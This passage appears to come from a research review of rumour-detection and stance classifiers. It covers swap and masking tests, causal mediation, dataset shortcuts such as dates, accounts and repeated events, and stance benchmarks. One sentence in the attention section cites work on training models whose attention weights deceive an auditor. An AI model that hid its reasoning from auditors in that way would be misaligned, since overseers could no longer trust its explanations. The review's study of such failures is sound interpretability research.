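A swap test replaces the post with a different real post instead of leaving it blank. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, used both masking and swapping on a stance classifier. Most of its predictions for denials, questions and comments stayed the same.

Swapped threads are hard to score for veracity because a good fact-checker would judge the new claim. It makes more sense to compare each prediction with two labels, one from the post's original thread and one from the replies' original thread. Predictions that consistently match the replies' label indicate that the model relies on replies. If it does, swapping the replies while keeping the post should change many predictions, much as planted replies would.

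The result depends on which post replaces the original. If the new post comes from the same event or has the same label, it may contain the cue the model was using, and the prediction will stay the same even if the model relies on the post. Replacements should therefore come from other events and include both labels. Even then, the mismatch between post and replies may affect the prediction, as when a post about a flood appears above replies about an actor's death.

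### The same replies under opposite claims

Paired items avoid much of this mismatch. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) developed the method for language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, kept the text that might give away the label, and rewrote the rest so that the correct label changed. One researcher edited 600 items by hand, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers.

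RoBERTa, given the full input, reached 75% to 90% accuracy on seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% on the eighth, from neutral to entailment. The word-based model scored 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set, which suggests that the edits had not added obvious giveaways. RoBERTa could therefore use the rest of the input in most cases, even though a model that never saw that part had reached 70% on one dataset and 65% on the other. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign, but not proof that the full model ignores the rest of the input.

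Researchers would keep the replies in a thread and reverse the claim, for example by changing "the actor has died" to "the actor is alive". A model that relies only on the replies will give both versions the same label.

If the replies only say "fake", a model that labels both claims "false" may have ignored the post, or it may have used the post but given the replies more weight. A better reply would be "his agent just posted a video of him from this morning", which contradicts the first claim, that he is dead, and supports the second, that he is alive. A model that uses replies as evidence about the claim should therefore change its label. An unchanged label suggests that the model isn't connecting the reply to the claim, though it may be unable to make the inference. A changed label isn't conclusive either, because the model may be reacting only to the word "alive".

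### Causal mediation analysis

Researchers can also measure how much each part of an input affects one particular prediction. Tian, Zhang and Lau (2024), in *CMA-R*, adapted causal mediation analysis to rumour classifiers. This is a method for separating the overall effect of a change from the part of the effect that passes through an intermediate step, which here is the model's neurons. They applied it to stories from PHEME, each of which groups about 20 source posts on one news claim, together with their replies:

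1. Run the trained model on the whole story and record its probabilities for "true", "false" and "unverified".
2. Mask one source post and its replies, run the model again and measure how far the probabilities move. This is the total effect.
3. Repeat this for every source post and rank the posts by their effect.
4. Return to the full story, but replace the neuron values for one word with the values from the masked run. The resulting change is the indirect effect, which ranks the words.

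The researchers combined two measures of distance. The first is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and the second is the largest factor by which any probability rises or falls. If the probabilities change from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first distance is 0.4 and the second is 2.5.

They tested the method on 46 stories in which journalists had marked a "turnaround" post, meaning the post that settled whether the story was true. With DUCK, the most accurate classifier they tested, the post with the largest effect was the turnaround post in 65% of stories. This rose to 70% when they also trained the classifier on Twitter15 and Twitter16. Picking a post at random would succeed 5% of the time. A method based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, reached 46% to 48%, and attention weights reached 26% to 30%.

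These results don't show whether DUCK relied on posts or replies, because Tian and colleagues masked each source post together with its replies. Masking them separately would be a simple extension, and if masking the replies had a much larger effect, that would indicate that DUCK relied on them. This test would still have the problems of blanking. It could also miss redundant evidence, since masking one of several denials may change little while the others remain.

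Agreement with journalists is also indirect evidence that the method works. A classifier might base its verdict on a post that no journalist would consider important, and an accurate explanation of that verdict would then disagree with the journalists.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

A large attention weight on the replies does not prove that the model used them. Later layers can discard what the replies contributed, and a reply's vector may already contain information from the source post if an earlier layer mixed the two.

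Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith often had to set many of the highest attention weights to zero before a prediction changed, according to a summary in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). That paper also describes a way to train models whose attention weights could deceive an auditor.

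Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that alternative attention weights, even where they exist, do poorly on a diagnostic test, so the original weights may still carry useful information. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this research used encoder models for classification. The research is directly relevant here because BERT is an encoder.

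Attention weights are most persuasive when they look sensible, as when dEFEND gave the most weight to a comment on the limits of presidential power. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations like this from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. In Tian and colleagues' test, dEFEND's attention picked out the turnaround post in only 20% to 22% of stories. Attention weights can suggest which replies to swap or mask, but showing that those replies affect the verdict still requires changing them and rerunning the model.

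### A test protocol for thread classifiers

1. Use an event-separated split, or a forward chronological split if the dataset has no event labels. Train the full model with several random seeds, since equally accurate models may rely on different inputs.
2. Train the same architecture on posts alone and on replies alone, to find out which parts are sufficient.
3. Select the test threads on which those two models disagree, and count how often the full model's label matches each.
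4. Swap the posts in the test threads for posts from other events, without retraining. Then restore the posts and swap the replies. Compare the predictions with the labels of both original threads.
5. Blank the posts as a secondary check, and report the share of unchanged predictions for each label.
6. Write pairs of opposite claims with the same factual replies, and have a second person label them without seeing the intended answers.

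The evidence that the model relies on replies is strong if, for every seed, swapping the replies changes far more predictions than swapping the posts, and the model gives most of the paired claims the same label. If the results differ across seeds, researchers should report the range.

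## How do the datasets put the answer outside the claim?

Researchers building a rumour dataset usually get posts already shown to be false from a fact-checking service, and must get comparison posts from somewhere else. The two groups can then differ in author, date, topic and audience. A classifier can learn any of these differences and still score well on a random split.

### How researchers collected the Weibo posts

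The false rumours in Weibo 16 and Weibo 20 come from the platform's community management centre, which rules on users' reports of misinformation. Most of these posts presumably had at least one reader sceptical enough to report them. False posts that everyone believed would have drawn few denials in their replies, and they were unlikely to reach the datasets.

Mu and colleagues describe the non-rumours as posts from mainstream media accounts, but the datasets' makers describe them differently. For Weibo 16, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Attention-based Rumor Detection Model with Tree-structured RvNN*, collected ordinary threads that nobody had reported as rumours. For Weibo 20, Rao, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *STANKER*, took posts on trending topics that Weibo recommended, and assumed they were true. Many of these posts may still come from news outlets. Whichever description is right,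 false rumours got into the data through an official ruling, while non-rumours got in because they were popular, came from a news outlet or nobody had reported them.

For Weibo 20, Rao and colleagues gathered 4,411 rumours and kept 3,034 after discarding duplicates and rumours without replies. The training data therefore has no examples of false rumours that nobody answered. They also tried to balance rumours and non-rumours across 15 topics, which weakens topic as a cue to the label. Other datasets do contain this cue. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, according to *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025), the non-rumours cover a very different mix of topics from the rumours. The topics of the non-rumours are closer to those of unlabelled tweets, which are mostly about entertainment.

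Dates are a more serious problem. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) found in *It's about Time* that the rumours and non-rumours in Weibo 16 and Twitter16 do not overlap in time, so a program could in principle get every label right from the date alone. The classifiers don't read the date, but the text can hint at it, because posts and replies mention current events and use the slang of their time.

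An ordinary chronological split of such a dataset would leave only one label in the test set. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras therefore sorted and split each class by date separately, then combined the parts. Mu and colleagues probably did something similar in their later study, which supplies the replies-only results, since its Weibo 16 scores imply test sets with about equal numbers of both labels. But a model trained on such a split still learns from rumours of one period and non-rumours of another, so even the forward chronological scores on Weibo 16 may partly reflect differences between periods.

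The replies may also contain the official verdict. Ma and colleagues report that the average Weibo 16 thread spans 2,461 hours, more than three months, which is long enough for some replies to be posted after the centre's ruling and repeat it. For a tool meant to judge posts before any ruling exists, such replies would be leakage, meaning information that reveals the label and would not be available in real use.

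### A classifier that reads only the account

Mu and colleagues trained a support vector machine on only the poster's profile, without the claim or the replies. The table compares it with a support vector machine trained on both the post and the profile.

| Accuracy (%) | Weibo 16 random | Weibo 16 forward | Weibo 16 backward | Weibo 20 random | Weibo 20 forward | Weibo 20 backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
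| Profile only | 88.7 | 93.6 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 69.9 | 83.1 |
| Post and profile | 90.6 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 80.1 |

On the Weibo 16 forward split, the profile-only classifier scored 93.6% and the replies-only model scored 93.8%, a difference of about two posts. A model can therefore score that high on this split without any evidence about the claim, and the replies-only model might also be partly recognising the kind of account. On Weibo 20, the replies-only model beat the profile-only classifier by 11 to 15 points on every split, so the replies there contained useful information that a simple linear classifier couldn't get from the profile.

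Adding the post made the classifier less accurate on three of the six splits, by as much as 11.3 points, probably because words that predicted the label in one period led to wrong predictions in another.

On Twitter15, the profile-only classifier did poorly overall, but with a random split its F1 was much higher for non-rumours (0.609) than for false rumours (0.050). The account helped to identify ordinary news but was almost useless for telling whether a rumour was false. This is probably because of how the dataset was assembled. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) points out that the makers of Twitter15 and Twitter16 balanced the labels partly by adding news from verified media accounts.

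Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found an extreme case in ISOT, a popular corpus of news articles without replies. Its real articles all come from one news agency, and its fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject category reached a perfect F1 score, because the real and fake articles share no categories.

Verma then removed the category, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, which had contaminated 19.4% of the test set. A classifier given the remaining text still had an F1 of 0.981, down from 0.994, apparently because each publisher's style runs through the whole article. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, three models trained on ISOT had a ROC-AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting "fake" and "rumour" from the Weibo replies could also leave accuracy high, in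 which case the model might be using many small differences between the two audiences.

### Repeated events

Twitter15 began with claims from Snopes, a fact-checking site. Its original collectors took keywords from the web address of each Snopes article and adjusted them by hand until a Twitter search returned relevant tweets, according to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025). This method returns many tweets about the same event, often in nearly the same words.

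Those tweets usually share a label too. Wu and Hooi found 80 posts in Twitter15 about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A model that links his name with "true" will do well on these posts under a random split. In both Twitter15 and Twitter16, more than 70% of the posts belong to events with over five such posts. PHEME is even more concentrated, with the five largest events supplying 96% of the posts in the sample that Wu and Hooi used.

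The labelling also introduces errors. Snopes had rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated a photo. The keyword search also found a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photo, and that tweet was also labelled "false".

Ma and colleagues label a tweet "true" if it denies or questions a false rumour. But a question asserts nothing, so "true" can simply mean that the tweet doesn't endorse the rumour. The rule also makes replies harder to interpret, because "yes, it's fake" is a sign that a tweet is true when it replies to a correct denial.

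Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras counted how many test posts were near-copies of training posts, differing by at most two or three words. Their BERT models read only the post and chose between two labels. The accuracies below are calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Near-copies, random split | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy without near-copies | Near-copies, chronological split | Accuracy, chronological split |
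|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 35 of 149 | 91.9% | 89.5% | 3 of 148 | 57.4% |
| Twitter16 | 26 of 83 | 94.0% | 93.0% | 6 of 82 | 58.5% |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 | 87.1% | 86.1% | 39 of 1,161 | 74.1% |
| Weibo 16 | 129 of 933 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 41 of 933 | 89.4% |

BERT labelled nearly all the near-copies correctly, but removing them from the random test sets lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Accuracy is about 35 points lower on chronological splits than on random ones for the two Twitter datasets, and 13 points lower for PHEME. Near-copies therefore account for little of that gap. Most of it must come from other differences, such as differently worded posts about the same event, which the near-copy count excludes, and changes in topics over time.

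Models that read more than the post also lose accuracy on chronological splits. Mu and colleagues tested Bi-GCN, which reads the replies, on Twitter16. Its accuracy was 85.4% with a random split, 48.9% with a forward chronological split and 51.7% with a backward one. For some labels, the models did worse than random guessing. On the backward split of Twitter15, Bi-GCN's F1 for unverified rumours was 0.118, compared with 0.254 for guessing.

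### Shared words and clue words

To measure how similar two sets of posts are, Mu and colleagues compared their vocabularies:

overlap = (distinct words in both sets) / (distinct words in either set)

On Twitter15, the overlap between the training and test posts was 19.6% with a random split, and BERT's accuracy was 61.5%. With a forward split, the overlap was 11.2% and the accuracy was 36.6%. Across five datasets and three splits, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.865. It was 0.879 when overlap was measured as twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two vocabulary sizes.

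These correlations look stronger than they are because they combine datasets with two labels and datasets with four. The four-label Twitter datasets have both low overlap and low accuracy, but their accuracy would be lower anyway with more labels to choose from. Among the nine results for two-label datasets, the first correlation is about 0.75, which is still a clear relationship. The same measure doesn't explain the replies-only results, where the overlap between training and test replies ranged only from 24.8% to 26.7% while accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 94.4%.

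Total overlap also matters less than which words the sets share. In *True or False*, Ni, Li and Kao (2021) trained BERT on the true and false posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16, without replies. They looked for words that appeared in at least 5% of posts and, when present, received an average of at least 80% of the model's attention. They found three: "Obama", "Paul" and "Sydney". More than 90% of the posts containing "Obama" were false, while "Paul" and "Sydney" were associated with true posts.

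Attention weights alone are weak evidence, so Ni and colleagues also rewrote the posts containing these words to mean the opposite and reversed the labels to match. Changing only the "Obama" posts lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 84.8% on Twitter15 and from 91.1% to 81.5% on Twitter16. Changing the "Paul" or "Sydney" posts as well lowered it to 73.1% on Twitter15 and 68.6% on Twitter16.

The total drop on Twitter15, 16.6 points, equals the combined share of posts containing "Obama" or "Paul", which suggests that the model got nearly every altered post wrong. But some of the new labels are doubtful. One original post mourned the driver who died with Walker, "that no one cares about because he wasn't famous". The rewritten version says that many people care because he was famous, and it is unclear why that should be labeled false.

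Ni and colleagues found that adding "in Sydney" to "Human blood is generally blue" changed a model's verdict from false to true. On 200 common-sense statements, half of them false, BERT models trained on five datasets were right only 48% to 52% of the time. Although these models were trained on the full text of the posts, they had learned little about whether a statement is true.

### Testing on new events

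Wu and Hooi tested how accurate eight existing models remain when no event appears in both the training and test sets. Four of the models use the structure of the thread, and four are language models. Twitter15 and Twitter16 come with event identifiers that sort their posts into 298 and 182 events, respectively, so they can be split this way, although Mu and colleagues later treated such a split as impossible. For PHEME, Wu and Hooi used a sample of 973 threads with roughly equal numbers of all four labels, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy on every dataset.

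| Accuracy (%) | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, events mixed | 74.0–89.2 | 72.7–90.2 | 58.3–69.2 |
| Eight models, events separated | 30.5–42.8 | 28.8–44.3 | 37.3–43.4 |
| Interaction count and time range only, events separated | 44.2 | 55.6 | 26.9 |
| Wu and Hooi's best model, events separated | 61.8 | 64.9 | 46.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a drop in accuracy of more than 40%, meaning percentage points. The drop was that large on the two Twitter datasets, but a little over 20 points on PHEME. Wu and Hooi suggest that it was smaller on PHEME because journalists labelled the threads individually, whereas posts in the Twitter datasets mostly inherit the label of their event. Accuracy on PHEME was also lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

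The third row of the table comes from a classifier that uses only the number of replies and reposts and the length of time over which they arrived. It beat all eight models on both Twitter datasets.

Wu and Hooi attribute this to merged sources. Twitter16 combines several earlier collections. In one of them, every tweet is labelled "true", and these tweets all spread quickly and drew relatively few replies and reposts. Putting different events in the training and test sets doesn't remove this cue, because both sets still contain tweets from the same collection. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, the classifier did little better than chance.

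Whether the words of the replies helped also depended on the dataset. Wu and Hooi compared a simple model that reads only the source post with one that averages the word counts of the post and its replies. On new events, adding the replies raised accuracy from 33.8% to 48.7% on Twitter15 but lowered it from 42.8% to 32.6% on PHEME. They suggest that PHEME's source posts are more informative because they were labelled individually, and that Twitter15's threads have richer patterns of spread. The merged sources could be another reason if each collection also attracted its own style of reply.

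Wu and Hooi's remedy is a method called Publisher Style Aggregation. It gathers the poster's other posts in the dataset, sums or averages their word vectors, and extracts a style vector s from the result. The model adds this to the vector h for the current post or thread:

label probabilities = softmax(W₂ᵀ(h + W₁ᵀ s))

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The idea comes from human fact-checkers, who often look through a user's page to judge the user's credibility. The method raised accuracy on new events over the best existing model by 19.0 points on Twitter15, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME. About six of the 19.0 points on Twitter15 came from the simple averaging model to which Wu and Hooi added the style vector.

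This remedy also uses information outside the claim. It works because most publishers in Twitter15 have posts with only one label, and the same account can appear in both training and test data even when events are separated. A user's record is legitimate evidence if it reflects how reliable that user is. But where the non-rumours partly come from verified news accounts, a style vector can also reveal how a post got into the dataset. The small gain on PHEME is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. A split that separates publishers as well as events would be a better test.

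### Reversing the cue on purpose

Wan and colleagues studied shortcuts more systematically in *Truth over Tricks*, the paper with the experiment on emotional tone. They tested seven detectors on 16 benchmarks, including RumourEval, PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16. Two were prompted language models, two were classifiers built on BERT and DeBERTa, and three used methods designed to reduce bias.

In one set of experiments, the researchers used cues already present in the data: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. They chose the training and test items so that the link between cue and label in the training data was reversed in the test data. On Twitter15, the DeBERTa detector's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 35.0% when they reversed the link for sentiment, and from 73.9% to 47.8% when they reversed it for topic. The effect varied a lot,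 and on some benchmarks accuracy did not change or rose.

In the other set, Llama 3 rewrote the texts to add a cue. For example, false items might get complex words and true items simple ones in training, and the reverse in testing. Human annotators judged that the rewriting largely preserved whether a text was true. On average across the 16 benchmarks, the word-choice cue reduced the BERT detector's accuracy from 78.1% to 7.0% and DeBERTa's from 80.2% to 6.4%. Across the five trained detectors, adding a sentiment, tone or word-choice cue cut accuracy by 76% to 92% of its original value. Asking Llama 3 to imitate writers of different ages or genders had little effect, probably because the imitations were unconvincing.

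The cue pointed to the wrong label for every test item, so an accuracy of 7%, far worse than guessing, means that the detector followed the cue about 93% of the time. The experiment is deliberately extreme because the cue predicts every label correctly in training. It shows how readily detectors learn a perfect shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary benchmark score comes from weaker ones.

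The accuracy of the two prompted language models barely changed, presumably because they were not trained on the altered data. It was low to begin with, at 53.9% and 58.8%, but both models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Wan and colleagues then tried to remove the cues by having a language model rewrite every text before training and testing. The model paraphrased the text, summarised it or neutralised the relevant feature. The table shows how well the best of these three methods worked for BERT, whose accuracy on the original texts was 78.1%.

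| Added cue | Accuracy with the cue | Best accuracy after rewriting | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | paraphrase |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | paraphrase |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 44.1% | summary |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 40.0% | summary |

Rewriting recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to word-choice cues but less than half of that lost to sentiment cues. The paper reports improvements of up to 838%, a relative figure for a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. With the age and gender cues, which had done little harm, rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about two to four points.

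Wan and colleagues tested only detectors that read the text of a post or article, so none of these experiments included replies. They note that social context may introduce further shortcuts. Their method of reversing a cue would be easy to apply to replies, for instance by training on false posts with sceptical replies and testing on false posts with supportive ones. Their remedy, rewriting the text with a language model, would be harder to adapt. If the model rewrote "fake, his agent just posted" in neutral words but kept the denial, the cue would remain. If it dropped the denial, it would discard evidence that a fact-checker would want.

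## Can a model judge a reply without reading the post it answers?

A model can judge many replies correctly without reading the posts they answer. "This is false", for example, is a denial under almost any post. When Li and Scarton hid the source posts in RumourEval 2019, annotators still recognised 51% of the denials in the validation set (the part used for tuning models) and 72% of those in the test set.

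This matters because stance is the most defensible way to infer a verdict from replies. A classifier that goes straight from a thread to "true" or "false" can use any difference between the audiences of true and false claims. A stance-based system first labels each reply as supporting, denying, questioning or just commenting on the claim, then combines the labels. People can check these labels, and each one describes a reply's position on the claim. Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues (2016), in *Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task*, propose combining them to flag highly disputed rumours. Even if denials do tend to indicate that a claim is false, the method can't work unless the stance labels are right.

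Early stance classifiers already relied on the reply's own words. Zubiaga and colleagues built one that used features such as negation words and question marks, along with the typical order of stances in a thread. It never compared the reply's words with the claim's. It mislabelled 76% of denials as comments, perhaps because comments often contain negations too.

### Scoring a stance classifier

Because most replies are comments, a stance classifier can be accurate and still miss every denial, as the most accurate system in the 2017 edition of RumourEval did. Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020), in *Measuring What Counts*, therefore proposed a score that gives most weight to the two stances that help most in verifying a rumour:

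weighted F2 = 0.40 · F2(support) + 0.40 · F2(deny) + 0.15 · F2(query) + 0.05 · F2(comment)

For each label, F2 = 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Unlike F1, it penalises missed items more than false alarms. Scarton and colleagues chose the four label weights by hand. A program that labels every reply a comment gets a weighted F2 of about 0.05 on RumourEval 2019.

### Replies that make sense on their own

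Li and Scarton used the Twitter part of RumourEval 2019. Two annotators saw each reply without its source post, guessed its stance, and decided whether they would need the post to infer it. If the guess didn't match the dataset's label, the researchers put the reply in the "post needed" group. The annotators covered every support, denial and query in the validation and test sets, plus 50 random comments from each.

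| Stance | Recognisable without the post, validation | Recognisable without the post, test |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 20 (29%) | 12 (13%) |
| Deny | 35 (51%) | 66 (72%) |
| Query | 42 (40%) | 17 (30%) |
| Comment | 0 | 0 |

The denials that are recognisable without the original post are mostly blunt, like "Fake news!!". By contrast, one post reports that at least 10 people have died in the shooting at the French newspaper Charlie Hebdo, and a reply reads only "11 killed". The dataset labels this reply a denial, which is debatable because 11 deaths are consistent with "at least 10". Even if the label is right, nobody could tell from the reply alone that it disputes anything.

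Most of the recognisable supporting replies are retweets or quotes. These repeat the post, so the annotators could still see the claim. Some queries, such as "blood clot?", were too vague to recognise.

The reliability of the grouping is unclear. Li and Scarton report 72.5% agreement between the annotators and a Cohen's kappa of 0.565, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those figures don't fit a yes-or-no judgement, because when two people choose between two categories and agree 72.5% of the time, kappa can't exceed about 0.49. The figures may describe the four-way stance guesses instead. The "post needed" group also probably includes some replies whose official label is wrong, because a mismatch with that label was enough to put a reply there.

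### Models with and without the post

The researchers then trained two versions of BERTweet, a relative of BERT pretrained on English tweets. One read only the reply, and the other also read the source post. They also tested a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, which received instructions but no training on the task. All scores below are for the test set, and the BERTweet scores are averages over five random seeds.

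| Model and input | All replies, weighted F2 | Post needed, weighted F2 | Post needed, F2 for support | Post needed, F2 for denials | Post not needed, weighted F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, reply only | 0.477 | 0.346 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.749 |
| BERTweet, post and reply | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA, reply only | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA, post and reply | 0.419 | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.234 | 0.685 |

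BERTweet scored 0.477 without the post and 0.435 with it. On the older RumourEval 2017 data, the two versions scored almost the same (0.425 and 0.426), so I would not conclude that reading the post makes the model worse.

 The safer conclusion is that it didn't help.

The reply-only model scored more than twice as high on replies that don't need the post as on those that do. Two features of the first group exaggerate this gap. It includes only replies that humans labelled correctly without the post, so it was selected to be easy. It also has no replies in the "comment" class, so a model that overuses "deny" has no comments to mislabel and makes fewer mistakes.

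In the "post needed" group, BERTweet's weighted F2 was slightly lower with the post (0.329) than without it (0.346), even though this is where the post should help. Seeing the post helped a little with support and hurt with denials. But only about 26 denials in the test set need the post, so a few replies could account for the drop.

Including the post improved LLaMA's results, but mostly on replies that humans could judge without it. On those replies, its F2 for denials rose from 0.093 to 0.714. If the post mainly helped by clarifying ambiguous replies, the gain should have been larger on replies that humans couldn't judge alone. Perhaps LLaMA didn't detect from the reply alone that there was a claim to deny.

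Four older systems that read the whole conversation scored between 0.150 and 0.371, worse than either version of BERTweet. Among the supporting and denying replies that can't be classified without the post, three of these systems misclassified every one that the reply-only BERTweet had missed. Li and Scarton therefore doubt that such systems use the post. But training may explain much of the gap in overall scores. The researchers gave rare labels extra weight when they trained BERTweet, and doing the same for another model, PT-HCL, raised its score from 0.292 to 0.452. They ran at least one of the four older systems, Branch-LSTM, as its makers had trained it.

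Other kinds of stance data show a similar pattern. *tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) describes a simple classifier that matched human performance on one Twitter dataset without seeing the target (the person, topic or claim that the stance is about). *Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) also reports that earlier models do about equally well with and without the target, and tries to correct this by increasing the model's attention to the target. Rumour replies differ in that a model can correctly label "Fake news!!" a denial without reading the post it answers, whereas opinions on a named target should be hard to classify without knowing the target.

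### Blanking and swapping the post

Li and Scarton tested whether the trained BERTweet used the post at all by masking it and by swapping it for a post from another rumour. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. Its labels are apparently the model's predictions, since it includes figures for comments in the "post not needed" group, where the annotators had found no comments.

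| Label | Post needed, blanked | Post needed, swapped | Post not needed, blanked | Post not needed, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 40.3% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 57.7% |
| Deny | 69.9% | 82.9% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Query | 98.7% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Comment | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.0% | 83.1% |

Some predictions should stay the same. "Fake news!!" should remain a denial, and a comment should usually remain a comment, because replies unrelated to the post count as comments. But the 82.9% of unchanged predictions for denials that need the post is suspicious. "11 killed" no longer denies anything under a post about another rumour, so a model that connected the two texts should have changed most of these labels.

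Support predictions were far more sensitive to swapping the post, with only 40% to 58% unchanged. They changed about as often when a human could recognise the support from the reply alone as when the post was needed, so the model wasn't using the post only for ambiguous replies. It may have learned to rely on shared wording, since many supporting replies quote the post. Swapping the post would remove that overlap even when the reply was clear on its own.

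### Training on the cases a reply-only model gets wrong

Li and Scarton designed a remedy that keeps the reply-only model and adds a second model to handle the replies it finds difficult:

1. Train BERTweet on replies alone. For each training reply, record p, the probability it gives to the correct stance.
2. Give each training reply a weight of 1 − p. If the model gives "Fake news!!" a 0.95 probability of being a denial, its weight is 0.05. If it gives "11 killed" only 0.10, the weight is 0.90, so that reply counts 18 times as much.
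3. Train a second model on the weighted replies. It encodes the post and the reply separately, then applies cross-attention: for each word in the reply, it computes how relevant each word in the post is, and takes an average of the post's word vectors weighted by that relevance.
4. Combine the two models' probabilities to choose the final label.

The combination reached a weighted F2 of 0.510 on RumourEval 2019 and 0.452 on the 2017 data, the best result on both. On the 2019 data, removing either new part dropped the score below the reply-only model's 0.477. It scored 0.458 without the weights, 0.438 without cross-attention, and 0.436 with neither.

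The gains were uneven:

| F2 on RumourEval 2019 | Reply-only BERTweet | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Support, post needed | 0.294 | 0.399 |
| Denials, post needed | 0.206 | 0.211 |
| Support, post not needed | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| Denials, post not needed | 0.894 | 0.901 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in recognising support. There was little improvement on denials that can't be recognised without the post, where reading only the reply is most likely to lead to a wrong verdict. One possible reason is that the reply-only model gets both mislabelled replies and replies that need the post wrong, so both receive a high weight. Li and Scarton don't report masking or swap tests for the combined model, so it is unclear how much more it relies on the post.

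### When the words of a reply are not enough

Even a model that reads every reply correctly on its own terms can get the stance wrong, because a reply may be answering something other than the rumour. If agreement is +1 and disagreement is −1, then

stance towards the rumour = (reply's stance towards the post it answers) × (that post's stance towards the rumour)

The reply "This is false" denies a rumour if the post it answers spreads the rumour, but supports the rumour if the post debunks it. Zubiaga and colleagues accounted for this when they converted the labels in PHEME, whose annotators had recorded only whether each reply agreed with the source post. They multiplied the reply's stance toward the post by the post's stance toward the rumour, using 1 for support and −1 for denial. This changed the labels of just 24 out of 4,519 tweets, because source posts in that dataset rarely deny a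 rumour. A model that always assumed the source post was spreading the rumour would therefore lose about half a percentage point of accuracy, too little to notice in a benchmark score.

Debunking posts can also cause a wrong verdict even when the reply's stance is labelled correctly. A reply of "yes, it's fake" under a correct debunking denies the rumour, but a classifier that counts denials as evidence against the source post would mark the debunking as false.

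The same reversal happens further down a thread. In the thread about soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, one user objects that the photo dates from before the shooting. If someone answered "that's not true", they would be defending the original post, but a reply-only model would count that as a second denial. Li and Scarton's results with and without the post cover only direct replies, so they don't measure this problem.

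*Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on longer exchanges. Its dataset contains 17,063 examples from Weibo discussions, and the task is to identify a user's stance on a given topic or claim from the conversation so far. The best model had a macro F1 of only 0.438 on topics and claims it had not seen in training. In a sample of 300 errors, which could each fall into several categories, 61% involved failing to take account of the earlier exchange between users and 21% involved missing sarcasm.

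Jokes are also difficult to score. One RumourEval post is an evidently satirical headline claiming that the politician Mike Pence is disappointed God never asked him to kill one of his children. A reply says there is a "lot of truth in this". The official label is support, and the annotators identified it without seeing the headline. Read with the headline, the reply looks more like a joke about Pence than a statement that the story is true. A model that sees only the reply is marked correct if it predicts support, but a verdict based on that label would count the joke as evidence for the claim.

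### Newer language models

Larger models can read both the post and the reply, but recent results suggest that they still have difficulty relating the two. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,482 post-reply pairs from X, with images in both the post and the reply. The models chose among seven labels, including "agree", "disagree" and "query". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79.9% accuracy, but its macro F1, which weights every label equally, was only 0.422. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.5% accuracy and GPT-5.1 reached 71.6%.

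On a subset of 800 pairs, the models also had to explain the post, the reply and the relation between them, and other language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. When the label was wrong, the average ratings were 4.51 for understanding the post, 4.24 for understanding the reply and 2.20 for explaining the relation. The last rating is low partly because the raters knew the correct label and would mark down an argument for a different one. The first two are more informative and suggest that the models seldom failed because they misread either message.

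The errors also skewed toward disagreement. Across the 12 models, 39.6% of predictions for replies that agreed with the post were "disagree". A system that tallied those labels would count support as opposition, which could make a true post look disputed. The weaker models probably account for much of this figure, and memes and reaction images make these replies harder to classify than typical ones.

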